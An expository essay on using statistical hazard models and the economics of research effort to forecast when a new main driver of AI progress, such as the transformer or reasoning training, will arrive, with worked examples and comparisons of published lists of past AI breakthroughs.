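# Hazard models for the arrival of a new driver of AI progress

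## Hazard rates and drivers of AI progress

A hazard model describes how long an event takes to occur and how its chance of occurring changes during the wait. "Hazard" is a statistical term here and implies no danger. Demographers apply such models to deaths, and engineers apply them to machine failures. They can also be applied to the arrival of the next method that becomes the main source of improvement in artificial intelligence. Since about 2010 the field has had several such methods, including deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and, more recently, reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model uses a yearly rate of arrival, which may rise or fall. The obvious candidates for changing it are research effort, which would raise it, and the using-up of easy ideas, which would lower it.

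### Drivers and transitions

A driver is the method or input whose improvement accounts for most AI progress in a period. A transition is the dated event in which a new driver replaces or joins the old one. The standard example is the move from recurrent networks to transformers.

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. Until 2017 such networks, especially the LSTM (long short-term memory), had the best results in translation and language modelling. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that each summary depends on the one before it, so a computer cannot process the words of one training example in parallel, however much hardware it has. The paper's transformer replaced recurrence with attention, which relates every position in the text directly to every other, so the number of sequential steps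 in a layer does not grow with the length of the text. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, an ensemble of convolutional networks, scored 26.36 and used more than three times the training computation.

Estimates differ on whether the transformer accounts for most of the progress of its period. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 103 transformer models with 127 others. They estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed sevenfold, which is about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attributed to it 72% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range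 of small sizes and found that the gap widens with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the computation to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gap becomes 352-fold. The exact share is uncertain because this extrapolates a long way from models of under 30 million parameters. But the 2024 paper warned that its estimate would be too low if the transformer also made extra computation more productive, and the scaling experiments suggest that it did.

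A driver is also narrower than a paradigm. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar uses "paradigm" in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, to mean the theories and methods that a research community accepts as its guide. Dhar counts four paradigms since the 1960s and treats the transformer as part of a larger shift to pre-trained models, not as a separate paradigm. A forecaster who counts paradigms will get a lower hazard rate than one who counts drivers, so a hazard rate is meaningful only if the event is defined.

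### Why a trend forecast needs the chance of a new driver

Much AI forecasting extrapolates past trends. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the research organisations Epoch AI and METR track training computation, benchmark scores and algorithmic efficiency, and project them forward. This method assumes that whatever produced a trend will keep producing it. If that assumption is wrong, progress could be faster or slower than projected.

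*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and shows that a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, to train these models to work through a problem in steps before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after the forecast date was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date as a worst case, and the one-year error was small, but an error in the slope produces larger errors over longer forecasts. On the index that Epoch AI maintains, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

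The speed-up may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

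The opposite failure is a driver that runs out before a successor arrives. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR had found that the horizon grew exponentially, doubling every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead and placed its midpoint, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. This has not held up as a sign of a coming plateau, since Epoch AI's index rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, as fast as before.

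Ge and colleagues' theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. They treat capability as a product of S-curves, one per technology, and prove that the product keeps climbing steeply until the last curve passes its midpoint, then levels off. Under this model, anyone who forecasts exponential progress is implicitly assuming that new technologies will keep arriving in time.

Scott Alexander takes the other side in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post. He argues that extending the current trend is the best forecast even if large language models stall, because a new paradigm would most likely start where they stopped and progress at the same rate. The change of slope after September 2024 is evidence against "the same rate". The rest of the argument depends on a new paradigm arriving soon. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already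 have, which implies a high hazard rate. At a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait would be ten years.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

Rodríguez's *Survival Models* starts from a waiting time, T, until a well-defined event. Some waits are censored, meaning the event had not happened when the analyst stopped looking. The wait for a new driver to replace AI's current one is censored, so the current driver's duration so far is a lower bound on its full duration.

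The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per year that a transition happens now, given that it has not happened yet. More exactly, take the probability that the event falls between t and t + dt, given that it has not come by t, divide by dt, and let dt shrink to zero. The cumulative hazard H(t) adds up the hazard from the start of the wait to time t:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The chance of no event by time t, which statisticians call the survival function, is then

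S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and the chance of at least one event is 1 − exp(−H(t)). Rodríguez derives this in two lines. The hazard equals the rate at which the logarithm of S(t) falls, and integrating from S(0) = 1 gives the exponential. A less formal route is to cut the wait into thin slices and multiply together the chances of getting through each one without an event.

A hazard of 0.2 a year gives an 18% chance, or 1 − exp(−0.2), that the event happens in the first year. The chance is slightly below 20% because the rate applies only until the event happens.

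Suppose that the hazard of a transition is 0.2 a year today. This is a round number for illustration, not an estimate. If it stays constant, five years accumulate a hazard of 1, and the chance of a transition within that time is 1 − exp(−1), about 63%. If it doubles every three years, the five-year total is

0.2 × (3 / ln 2) × (2^(5/3) − 1) ≈ 1.88

which gives about 85%. If it halves every three years the total is only 0.59, and the chance is about 45%.

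| Hazard, starting at 0.2 a year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every three years | 20% | 85% | over 99% |
| Constant | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| Halves every three years | 16% | 45% | 54% |

The three cases barely differ in the first column, so a forecaster would learn very little from a year or two of observation about which one is true. Over ten years they differ greatly. In the halving case, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.87, which leaves a 42% chance that no transition ever comes, whereas in the constant and doubling cases a transition is certain eventually.

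Even a constant hazard rate is a problem for trend forecasts. A five-year projection based on the current driver assumes no transition in that time, and at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year the probability of that is 37%.

The formula can also convert a published probability into a hazard rate. In October 2025, a 2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 98% chance that transformers would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The cumulative hazard is −ln(0.98), or 0.02, over roughly 14 months, which is less than 2% a year. This is thin evidence, since there were only 19 forecasters, and it covers only the narrow event of a rival architecture appearing and winning on most language benchmarks by that date. A new training method added to the transformer would count as a transition without changing the Metaculus answer, as happened with reasoning training.

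### Poisson and renewal processes

The hazard describes the wait for a single transition, so a model of several successive transitions must also specify what happens to the hazard after each one.

In a Poisson process, events arrive independently at a given rate. When the rate is constant, every waiting time has the same exponential distribution and the process is memoryless, so ten years without a transition don't change the chance of one next year. The rate can also vary with the date. It might rise through the 2020s because laboratories hire more researchers, but a transition in one month still doesn't change the chance of another in the next.

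A renewal process runs on a different clock. Its waiting times are independent draws from one distribution, so the hazard depends on the time since the last event and starts afresh after each one. A common choice for the waits is the Weibull distribution, which has a shape b and a scale s:

h(t) = (b/s) × (t/s)^(b−1), and H(t) = (t/s)^b

When the shape parameter is 1, the hazard is constant and the model reduces to the constant-rate Poisson process. The hazard rises as the driver ages if the shape parameter is above 1, and falls if it is below 1.

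The shape can make a large difference to the forecast after a period without a transition. With a scale of five years, the chance of a transition in the first five years is 63% whatever the shape. If none occurs, the chance of one in the next five years falls to 34% for a shape of 0.5, stays at 63% for a shape of 1 and rises to 95% for a shape of 2.

The shape parameter could plausibly be above or below 1. Dhar describes paradigms that run into bottlenecks. Expert systems stalled because engineers could not extract enough knowledge from human specialists, and the machine learning that followed needed people to design its input features by hand. If drivers tend to reach limits like these, replacement becomes more likely as a driver ages, and the shape parameter exceeds 1. It would be below 1 if one advance tends to lead to another soon after, or if long survival is a sign that a method is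 hard to beat. A Poisson process with a changing rate suits a forecaster who thinks the driver's age matters less than how many people are looking for its replacement. A model can include both the driver's age and calendar time, but each addition needs data to support it.

### More effort against harder ideas

One claim is that research effort raises the hazard rate, because more researchers, spending and experimental computation mean more attempts each year. Some attempts also succeed only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation whose advantage grows with computation can look modest in a small test. A laboratory with little computing power might therefore have tried the right idea and dropped it.

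The opposing claim is that ideas get harder to find because researchers take the easy ones first. Each year of work would then leave fewer easy ideas, so the same effort would produce a lower hazard rate.

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander suggests that fields usually gain researchers about as fast as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Alexander offers no measurements for this, and expects AI advances to come faster than the pattern implies because the field's workforce has grown so quickly.

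Both claims can be true, because the first compares two levels of effort this year given the same past, while the second compares two pasts given the same effort this year. For example, if a field runs 100 exploratory projects a year, each with a 1-in-500 chance of producing a new driver, the hazard is 0.2. Doubling the number of projects raises it to 0.4. If the accumulated work has meanwhile cut each project's chance to 1 in 1,000, the hazard returns to 0.2, and both claims hold.

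The example assumes that the extra projects are exploratory. Researchers hired to improve the current driver use money and computation but add little to the search for the next one.

Evenly spaced transitions would therefore be equally consistent with two strong effects that cancel or with two effects that are both close to zero. Once effort stops growing, the hazard starts to fall if the effects had been cancelling, because past work keeps accumulating and growing effort no longer offsets it. If both effects were near zero, the hazard stays the same.

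## How economic theory links the arrival rate to research effort

Economists have modelled both effects, mostly to explain why companies pay for research and why economies grow. The event in their models is usually a patentable invention, which is much smaller than a new driver of AI progress but is also an uncertain discovery that displaces whatever firms used before. Several of the models already contain a hazard rate, so a forecaster can use them with little change.

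### Patent races

In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to succeed wins the prize. In Loury's (1979) model, from *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm decides only how much to invest at the start. An investment of x gives the firm a constant hazard rate h(x), so its waiting time has an exponential distribution. If the firms' waiting times are independent, their hazards add up. Five firms, each with a hazard of 0.04 a year, have a combined hazard of 0.2 a year, so the average wait for the first success is five years.

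When more firms enter Loury's race, each one spends less because a rival is more likely to win first. The combined hazard still rises, so the invention comes sooner on average. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, reworked the model so that firms pay a running cost on top of a fixed one, and the running cost ends as soon as anyone succeeds. Under that assumption, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, and the combined hazard again rises with the number of firms.

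How much extra effort raises the hazard depends on the form it takes. In Loury's model, doubling a small firm's budget can more than double its hazard, but returns diminish beyond some size. Doubling the number of independent laboratories would double the hazard, while doubling the budget of one large laboratory would probably raise it by less. Assuming independence probably overstates the gain, because two laboratories that run the same experiment don't have two separate chances of success.

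Past spending has no effect in either model. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls such races memoryless. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built the same kind of arrival into a model of a whole economy. In their model, innovations arrive at a Poisson rate that rises with the amount of labour in research, and each innovation makes its predecessor obsolete.

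### Why economists added growing difficulty

If innovations arrive in proportion to the number of researchers, and each innovation raises productivity by the same percentage, doubling the number of researchers should double the economy's growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, started from similar evidence that US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. The patent finding is now in dispute, since a 45-year panel of US firms, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), shows patents per unit of research input rising.

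Jones, Kortum and Paul Segerstrom (1998) resolved the conflict with models in which further progress gets harder as research accumulates, so a steady flow of innovations requires a growing number of researchers. In a later paper, Jones concludes that the growth rate of income per person depends on the growth rate of the number of researchers, while the number itself affects only the level of income.

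### Why the nth attempt sets a record with chance 1/n

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the working paper behind the 1997 article, explains the growing difficulty by modeling research as sampling. Each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality, and it counts as an invention only if it beats every earlier draw.

The best of the first n draws is equally likely to be any one of them. The chance that it is the latest, and therefore that the nth draw sets a record, is 1/n. The expected number of records after n draws is

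1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.58

so a hundred draws yield about five records, a thousand about seven and a half, and ten thousand just under ten. If researchers make E draws a year and have made K in total, records arrive at a rate of E/K a year. This holds for any continuous distribution of quality. When research grows at a steady rate, the rate of records in each line of research settles at that same growth rate, however many researchers there are.

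The distribution does affect the size of the records. Kortum showed that the average percentage improvement stays constant only if ideas come from a Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail leaves room for very large improvements. In AI, most records would be too small to count as a new driver. Under a Pareto distribution, however, a fixed share of records beats the previous record by more than any given percentage, so the rate of large records is also proportional to E/K.

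Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, derived the same expression from uncertainty about how much work a single problem needs. His model assumes that the problem is solved once total resources reach some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. A prior belief with no preferred scale follows a power law. After K units of work have failed, the belief becomes a Pareto distribution that starts at K, and the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/K, where α measures how fast the distribution's tail falls off. With E units of work a year, the hazard is α × E/K.

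Few people have an opinion about α, so Cotton-Barratt also gives a version whose input is easier to estimate. The forecaster names an upper limit, y, on the resources the problem could need, and treats every doubling between K and y as equally likely to contain the threshold. The chance that the next unit of resources solves the problem is then 1/(K × ln(y/K)). If y is about twelve times K, the logarithm is 2.5 and the hazard is 0.4 × E/K.

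Both versions can mislead. They give some chance of success tomorrow, even when researchers can see that a solution is far off. The Pareto version also assumes that a solution exists. Some problems include a long, predictable stretch of work, such as a large training run to prove that a method scales, which sets a minimum on the total work needed.

The hazard falls here because each failed attempt is evidence that the current technology is very strong, whereas the usual explanation is that researchers pick the easy ideas first. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's model, writes the arrival rate in terms of the quality of the technology now in use. As long as that technology stays in place, each draw has the same chance of beating it, whatever the value of K. K enters because a forecaster doesn't know how strong the current technology is compared with what remains undiscovered,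 and has to infer this from the failed attempts. A forecaster who could measure how close rival methods had come to the current driver should therefore prefer that measurement to a count of past effort.

In a field with many open problems, the return to extra effort falls in much the same way, though the decline can be gentler. In another post, Cotton-Barratt imagined 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. As cumulative effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the return to an extra unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 predicted by the E/K rule. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the gentler decline is an artefact of the model, because it occurs when researchers run out of questions and crowd onto the few that remain, whereas real fields tend to find new ones.

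### One formula for the hazard

All of these models fit, exactly or approximately, into one formula:

h = c × E^λ × K^(−φ)

E is yearly research effort, K is cumulative effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall scale. One percent more effort this year raises the hazard by λ percent if past effort is the same. One percent more past effort lowers it by φ percent if this year's effort is the same. (Growth economists often use φ with the opposite sign, for the effect of the existing stock of ideas.)

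In the Aghion and Howitt model, and in a patent race that grows by adding identical firms, λ is 1 and φ is 0. For Kortum's records and Cotton-Barratt's single problem, both exponents are 1. Duplicated work would push λ below 1, and the 100-problem example corresponds to a φ of about 0.5. Researchers can't determine the values from theory alone, so they have to estimate them from measured returns to research.

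Suppose that effort grows at a constant rate g, so that E = E₀ × e^(gt). Adding up all past effort gives

K = E/g

plus a constant left over from the start of the field, which matters less and less as growth continues. Substituting this into the formula gives

h = c × g^φ × E^(λ−φ)

Only the last factor changes over time. It grows at g × (λ − φ) a year, so the hazard rises if λ is larger than φ, stays flat if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller.

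When both exponents equal 1, the formula reduces to h = c × g, so the hazard doesn't depend on the level of effort. A field with a million researchers has the same hazard as a field with a thousand if both have the same growth rate and the same c. With c = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the hazard is 0.2 a year. This growth rate is fast, since 0.5 compounded continuously is 65% a year. Neither number is an estimate for AI, but c = 0.4 has a simple interpretation in each search model. In Kortum's model, for a single line of research, it means that 40% of records are large enough to count as transitions. In Cotton-Barratt's, it corresponds to believing that success needs at most about twelve times the effort so far.

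### What happens when effort stops growing

Now let effort level off at its highest point. Researchers keep working, so K goes on rising by E every year. With both exponents equal to 1, the hazard t years later is

h = c × g / (1 + g × t) = 0.2 / (1 + 0.5t)

The arrival rate falls to 0.13 after one year, 0.10 after two and about 0.06 after five, although effort never drops. The chance of a transition within five years is 39%, compared with 63% if effort had continued to grow.

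This happens because the chance of a transition in this case depends only on how many times cumulative effort, K, doubles. Each doubling brings a 24% chance. While effort grows at 0.5 a year, K doubles every 1.4 years. After the freeze, the next three doublings take two, four and eight years.

Other exponents give very different results. In the table below, c varies by row to keep today's hazard at 0.2 a year, and effort has grown at 0.5 a year until now.

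| λ | φ | Hazard in five years if effort keeps growing | Hazard in five years if effort stops growing today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last column depends only on φ, because λ does not affect how the hazard changes once effort is constant. The hazard then falls by a factor of (1 + g × t)^φ.

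Dwarkesh Patel made a common argument about AI timelines in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that artificial general intelligence will come "this decade or bust", then softened "bust" to a lower probability per year. The computation used to train frontier systems has grown more than fourfold a year, but Patel argues that this growth cannot continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that training can absorb. He expects progress to come mostly from better algorithms after that, and since researchers will already have taken the easy gains there, the yearly probability "craters".

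Patel's claim is about the arrival of general intelligence, which might come through further scaling without any new driver. The end of scaling removes that route whatever the values of λ and φ. Patel's point about easy gains implies that φ is above zero, and if it is, the formula also implies that the hazard would fall. The size of the fall depends on which input counts as effort. If effort means experimental computation, and that has grown fourfold a year, then with λ and φ both at 1 a freeze would cut the hazard to about an eighth within five years. If effort means the number of researchers, which has surely grown more slowly, the fall would be smaller.

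A complete freeze is also an extreme case. If growth slowed from 0.5 to 0.1 a year instead, the hazard would still drop a lot, to about 0.08 after five years, but it would eventually level off at 0.04.

In a reply to Patel's essay, a writer of the *AI 2027* scenario expects AI to learn on the job several years sooner than Patel does, because algorithmic progress will speed up once AI can do the work of the best programmers, and again when AI automates research altogether. In the formula, AI systems that do research add to E. If they raised effort tenfold overnight and it stayed at that level, then with both exponents at 1, the hazard would jump from 0.2 to 2 a year and the chance of a transition in the first year would be 51%. But the extra effort would also use up the pool ten times as fast. Without a transition, the hazard would fall to 0.33 after one year and 0.08 after five. Automated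 research prevents this fall only if effort keeps growing or φ is small.

The harder objection is that φ could be negative. Doraszelski modelled a race in which past effort helps. In the model, a firm's hazard is the sum of a term for current effort and a term for accumulated knowledge, which fades over time as staff leave or forget. The same equations can describe experiments that take a while to finish, with the stock representing results still to come instead of knowledge. After a freeze in effort, the stock keeps rising until yearly losses match yearly additions. If effort had grown at 0.5 a year and a tenth of the knowledge faded each year, the stock would end up six times as large as on the day of the freeze, and the hazard would rise with it.

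In AI research, earlier work plausibly makes some later discoveries easier, even as the easy ideas run out. Reasoning training was possible only because earlier work had produced language models good enough to generate useful chains of thought. Patel notes that the method looks simple in retrospect but took laboratories a long time to get working, which suggests that practical experience also matters. The exponent φ measures the loss of easy ideas after subtracting the help from earlier work. Patel's conclusion about new methods requires φ to be positive, but the essay gives no evidence for this beyond the general plausibility of diminishing returns.

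### Whether a transition opens a fresh pool of ideas

Patel says the point about easy gains holds "at least under the deep learning paradigm". A new driver might come with easy ideas of its own. In the formula, some of the past effort in K would then stop counting after a transition.

Kortum's working paper has no such reset. The distribution of undiscovered ideas never changes, so all the effort that led to one record still lowers the arrival rate of the next. The lecture note shows that if the number of researchers is fixed, the frequency of innovations falls towards zero as the technology in use improves. It avoids this result by letting the distribution move. Researchers learn from each advance to look among more sophisticated technologies, so the worst idea they would consider improves in proportion to the best one in use. A fixed number of researchers then produces innovations at a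 constant frequency, as in Aghion and Howitt's model.

A partial reset lies between these cases. In the running example, with both exponents at 1 and a hazard of 0.2, a transition that makes half of past effort irrelevant immediately doubles the hazard to 0.4. If effort continues to grow at 0.5 a year, the hazard falls to 0.29 after one year and 0.23 after three, as new effort replaces what the reset removed. Transitions would tend to cluster, and a driver that had lasted several years would be less likely to be replaced in the next year than a new one, as in a renewal process with a shape parameter below 1.

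A new driver makes many improvements to itself possible, but it may or may not bring its own successor closer. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, makes a similar distinction about the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter held that a radical innovation can open new industries and set off a swarm of imitations and improvements. Later writers tested a different claim, that unrelated radical innovations cluster in time, which Silverberg says does not follow from Schumpeter's. In AI, the many refinements of the transformer after 2017 would be a swarm in this sense. They are evidence that the transformer opened up a new pool of improvements, but they give little evidence about whether the search for the next driver became easier.

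A more optimistic possibility is that the pool keeps growing. *Recipes and Economic Growth* treats new ideas as combinations of existing ingredients, so each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. In a search model, records arrive at the percentage growth rate of the number of draws. If researchers could evaluate every combination, that growth rate would rise as ingredients accumulated, and the hazard would rise with it, whereas in Kortum's model it stays constant. But AI researchers can combine known components far faster than they can train the results at scale, so for expensive experiments the number of draws probably depends more on the budget than on the number of combinations.

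### How much of the effort is exploratory

So far E has stood for all research effort, but only exploratory effort searches for a successor. *Research and Development in the Growth Process* makes this distinction between research, which aims at profits from future product lines, and development, which concerns present ones. In its model, firms do too little research, and a small subsidy that moved resources out of development would raise growth. An AI laboratory faces the same choice when it divides its computation between the next version of its current model and a method that might replace that model.

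In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for established firms to have less incentive to innovate than newcomers. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the incentive to innovate is the difference between a firm's profit with the innovation and its profit without it. Suppose a laboratory earns $10 billion a year from the current driver and would earn $15 billion from a successor. It would gain $5 billion a year, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer with no existing profit would gain the full $15 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect.

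Arrow's monopolist faced no competition. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum added rivals and uncertainty, using the same exponential waiting times as in Loury's race. In her model, the established firm invests less than its challenger if the innovation is drastic, meaning that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge. The result also holds in a 1985 extension with many challengers and a series of innovations. *Research and Development with a Generalized Hazard Function* also finds that current leaders invest less when the hazard takes a more general form, as long as it depends only on current spending.

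Pre-emption has the opposite effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may outspend a challenger, because losing the race means sharing a market that it now has to itself. Their model makes strong assumptions, including that the highest spender is almost certain to win the patent and that the patent keeps everyone else out of the new technology. But Gilbert reports that even when discovery is uncertain, it is easy to construct examples in which the established firm invests at more than twice the challenger's rate. This happens when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarises more recent work as showing that competition can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on the circumstances.

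The replacement effect is probably weaker for the leading AI laboratories than in Arrow's example. They compete with one another, and Gilbert notes that intense competition in the old product leaves less profit to lose. A new driver also need not destroy the old one's value. Reasoning training made large pre-trained models more useful, so a laboratory that had invested heavily in pre-training had a strong incentive to look for it. The effect should be strongest for a driver that made existing models, data and computing clusters obsolete, where the theory predicts that newcomers would do more of the searching. Easy copying also discourages research. A laboratory can rarely keep a new training method to itself for long, and Gilbert finds that without exclusive rights to a discovery, more competitors usually mean a smaller reward for each potential inventor.

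If exploration is a constant fraction of all effort, and only exploration uses up the pool of successors, then E and K are both multiplied by that fraction. When the exponents are equal, the fraction cancels, so a field that devotes 5% of its effort to exploration has the same hazard as one that devotes 50%. The first field makes fewer attempts each year, but it has also used up less of the pool.

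If laboratories suddenly halved the share, the hazard in the running example would drop from 0.2 to 0.1. It would recover to 0.15 after two years and 0.18 after five if effort kept growing at 0.5 a year. Total spending would show no break, so a forecaster who used it to measure E would miss the drop. Headcounts have a related weakness because they don't measure how widely researchers spread their attention, and Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that discovery also depends on this.

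If λ is larger than φ, devoting a low share of effort to exploration permanently lowers the hazard. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, a field that devotes a quarter of its effort to exploration has half the hazard of an equally large field that devotes all of it.

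## The dated record of past transitions in AI

A forecaster needs a dated list of past transitions to estimate a hazard rate from AI's own history. The people who have listed AI's breakthroughs disagree about how many there were and when they happened, although Lu and colleagues call them "recent, discrete, and dated".

### Five lists

Lu and colleagues count three breakthroughs since 2012: AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom; the transformer; and large language models. Jack Morris counts four in his 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*. He combines the transformer with the language models that use it, and adds reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Scott Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten has six entries and goes back to the 1950s. Dhar's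 *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* lists four paradigms, beginning with the expert systems of the late 1960s. The longest list comes from the Median Group, a research group that tried in 2018 to record every insight behind the AI of the time.

| List | Events | Transitions after the first | Rate per year, to 2026 | Years between events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 1950s neural networks; 1967 multi-layer perceptron; 2010 deep learning; 2017 transformer and language models; 2022 RLHF and chatbots; 2024 chain of thought | 5 | 0.07 | Roughly 12, then 43, 7, 5, 2 |
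| Morris, Freethink | 2012 deep networks; 2017 transformer and language models; 2022 RLHF; 2024 reasoning | 3 | 0.21 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2012 AlexNet; 2017 transformer; about 2022 large language models | 2 | 0.14 | 5, 5 |
| Dhar, *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* | Late 1960s expert systems; late 1980s machine learning; deep learning (no start date); about 2020 pre-trained models | 3 | 0.05 | About 20, then about 30 for two changes |
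| Median Group | Insights since 1945 at least as important as the LSTM | Many | Constant, by assumption | Not applicable |

The rate leaves out the first event on each list, because a period chosen to begin with a breakthrough is certain to contain one, and counting it would inflate the rate. Only two of the "three major breakthroughs in 14 years" came after the period began, which gives a rate of about 0.14 a year rather than 0.21. Similarly, Dhar's four paradigms make three transitions. *DBOT* (2025), a paper on an AI system for investment analysis that draws on Dhar's scheme, counts three shifts in sixty years.

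A constant hazard of 0.05 a year gives about a 22% chance of a transition within five years, and 0.21 a year gives about 65%. The lists also show different trends. The gaps in Alexander's list shrink from 43 years to two, which looks like a rapidly rising hazard, while the gaps between the three breakthroughs that Lu and colleagues count are equal.

### Publication or dominance

Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. It came to dominate general-purpose AI later. Dhar takes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the sign of a new paradigm. Most of the public first encountered the technology through ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up.

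The dates for the two training methods have the same problem. Morris dates RLHF to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but Paul Christiano and colleagues had published the method in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems when the prompt includes examples worked out step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The first models trained to reason this way came out in September 2024.

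| Date used | Deep learning | Transformer | RLHF | Reasoning | Years between events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | 2012 | 2017 | 2017 | 2022 | 5, 0, 5 |
| Dominance | 2012 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 8, 2, 2 |

The gaps between breakthroughs shrink from eight years to two when each is dated by when it became dominant, but the last gap is as long as the first when each is dated by publication. Morris's list mixes the two kinds of date, so its pattern of gaps falls in between. Even its 2012 entry is a date of dominance, because multi-layer networks were already decades old. Morris argues that the mechanisms behind all four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, if not earlier, so a strict list of inventions would include almost nothing recent.

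A driver has to account for most of the progress in its period, so a transition happens when the new method becomes dominant. Research effort mainly affects when the method is discovered, while the time from discovery to dominance depends more on how fast companies can scale it up. A model that links research effort to transitions therefore needs to include this lag, which was between two and five years for these three methods.

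### How large an event must be

RLHF is on Alexander's and Morris's lists but not on the other three. It turned a text predictor into an assistant that ordinary people could use, but developers were also scaling up pre-training quickly in those years, so RLHF probably did not account for most of the progress. Removing it from Morris's list leaves 2012, 2017 and 2024, with gaps of five and seven years, which changes an apparent acceleration into a slight slowdown.

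Morris's rule for the list is that each breakthrough let models learn from a new source of data at scale. AlexNet used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Transformers used the text of the web, RLHF used human ratings, and reasoning training uses verifiers, which are programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Under this rule, a better architecture counts as a transition only if it opens up new data. Morris suggests that without the transformer, LSTMs or some other network might have learned just as much from web text. As evidence, the essay cites a project that spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it matched a transformer trained on the same data.

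That shows a substitute can match the transformer in one setting, but Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs fall further behind as computation grows. Morris's counterfactual is therefore weak for LSTMs at the scale of current models. The rule is still useful, because two people applying it would probably produce similar lists, and few of the other lists come with a rule.

### Hindsight and recent detail

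Alexander lists landmarks "on the road to modern LLMs", so the list omits methods that led elsewhere, such as the expert systems that dominated much of AI in the 1970s and 1980s. Someone making a list in 1985 would have put expert systems near the top and might well have left out neural networks, which, as Lu and colleagues note, spent decades as a minority programme. Adding Dhar's expert systems and machine learning to Alexander's list would split the 43-year gap after 1967 into two stretches of about 20 years. Much of the acceleration in Alexander's list comes from leaving out drivers that didn't lead to today's models.

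Even specialists can miss a transition while it is happening. Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech researcher, wrote a widely used guide to the transformer. In the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), Rush recalled that the model's value for translation was obvious at once, but doubted having been able to foresee how important it would become in the rest of machine learning. A paper published in 2025 could be in the same position now. No list shows a transition since 2024, but a list written in 2026 can't include one that nobody has recognised yet.

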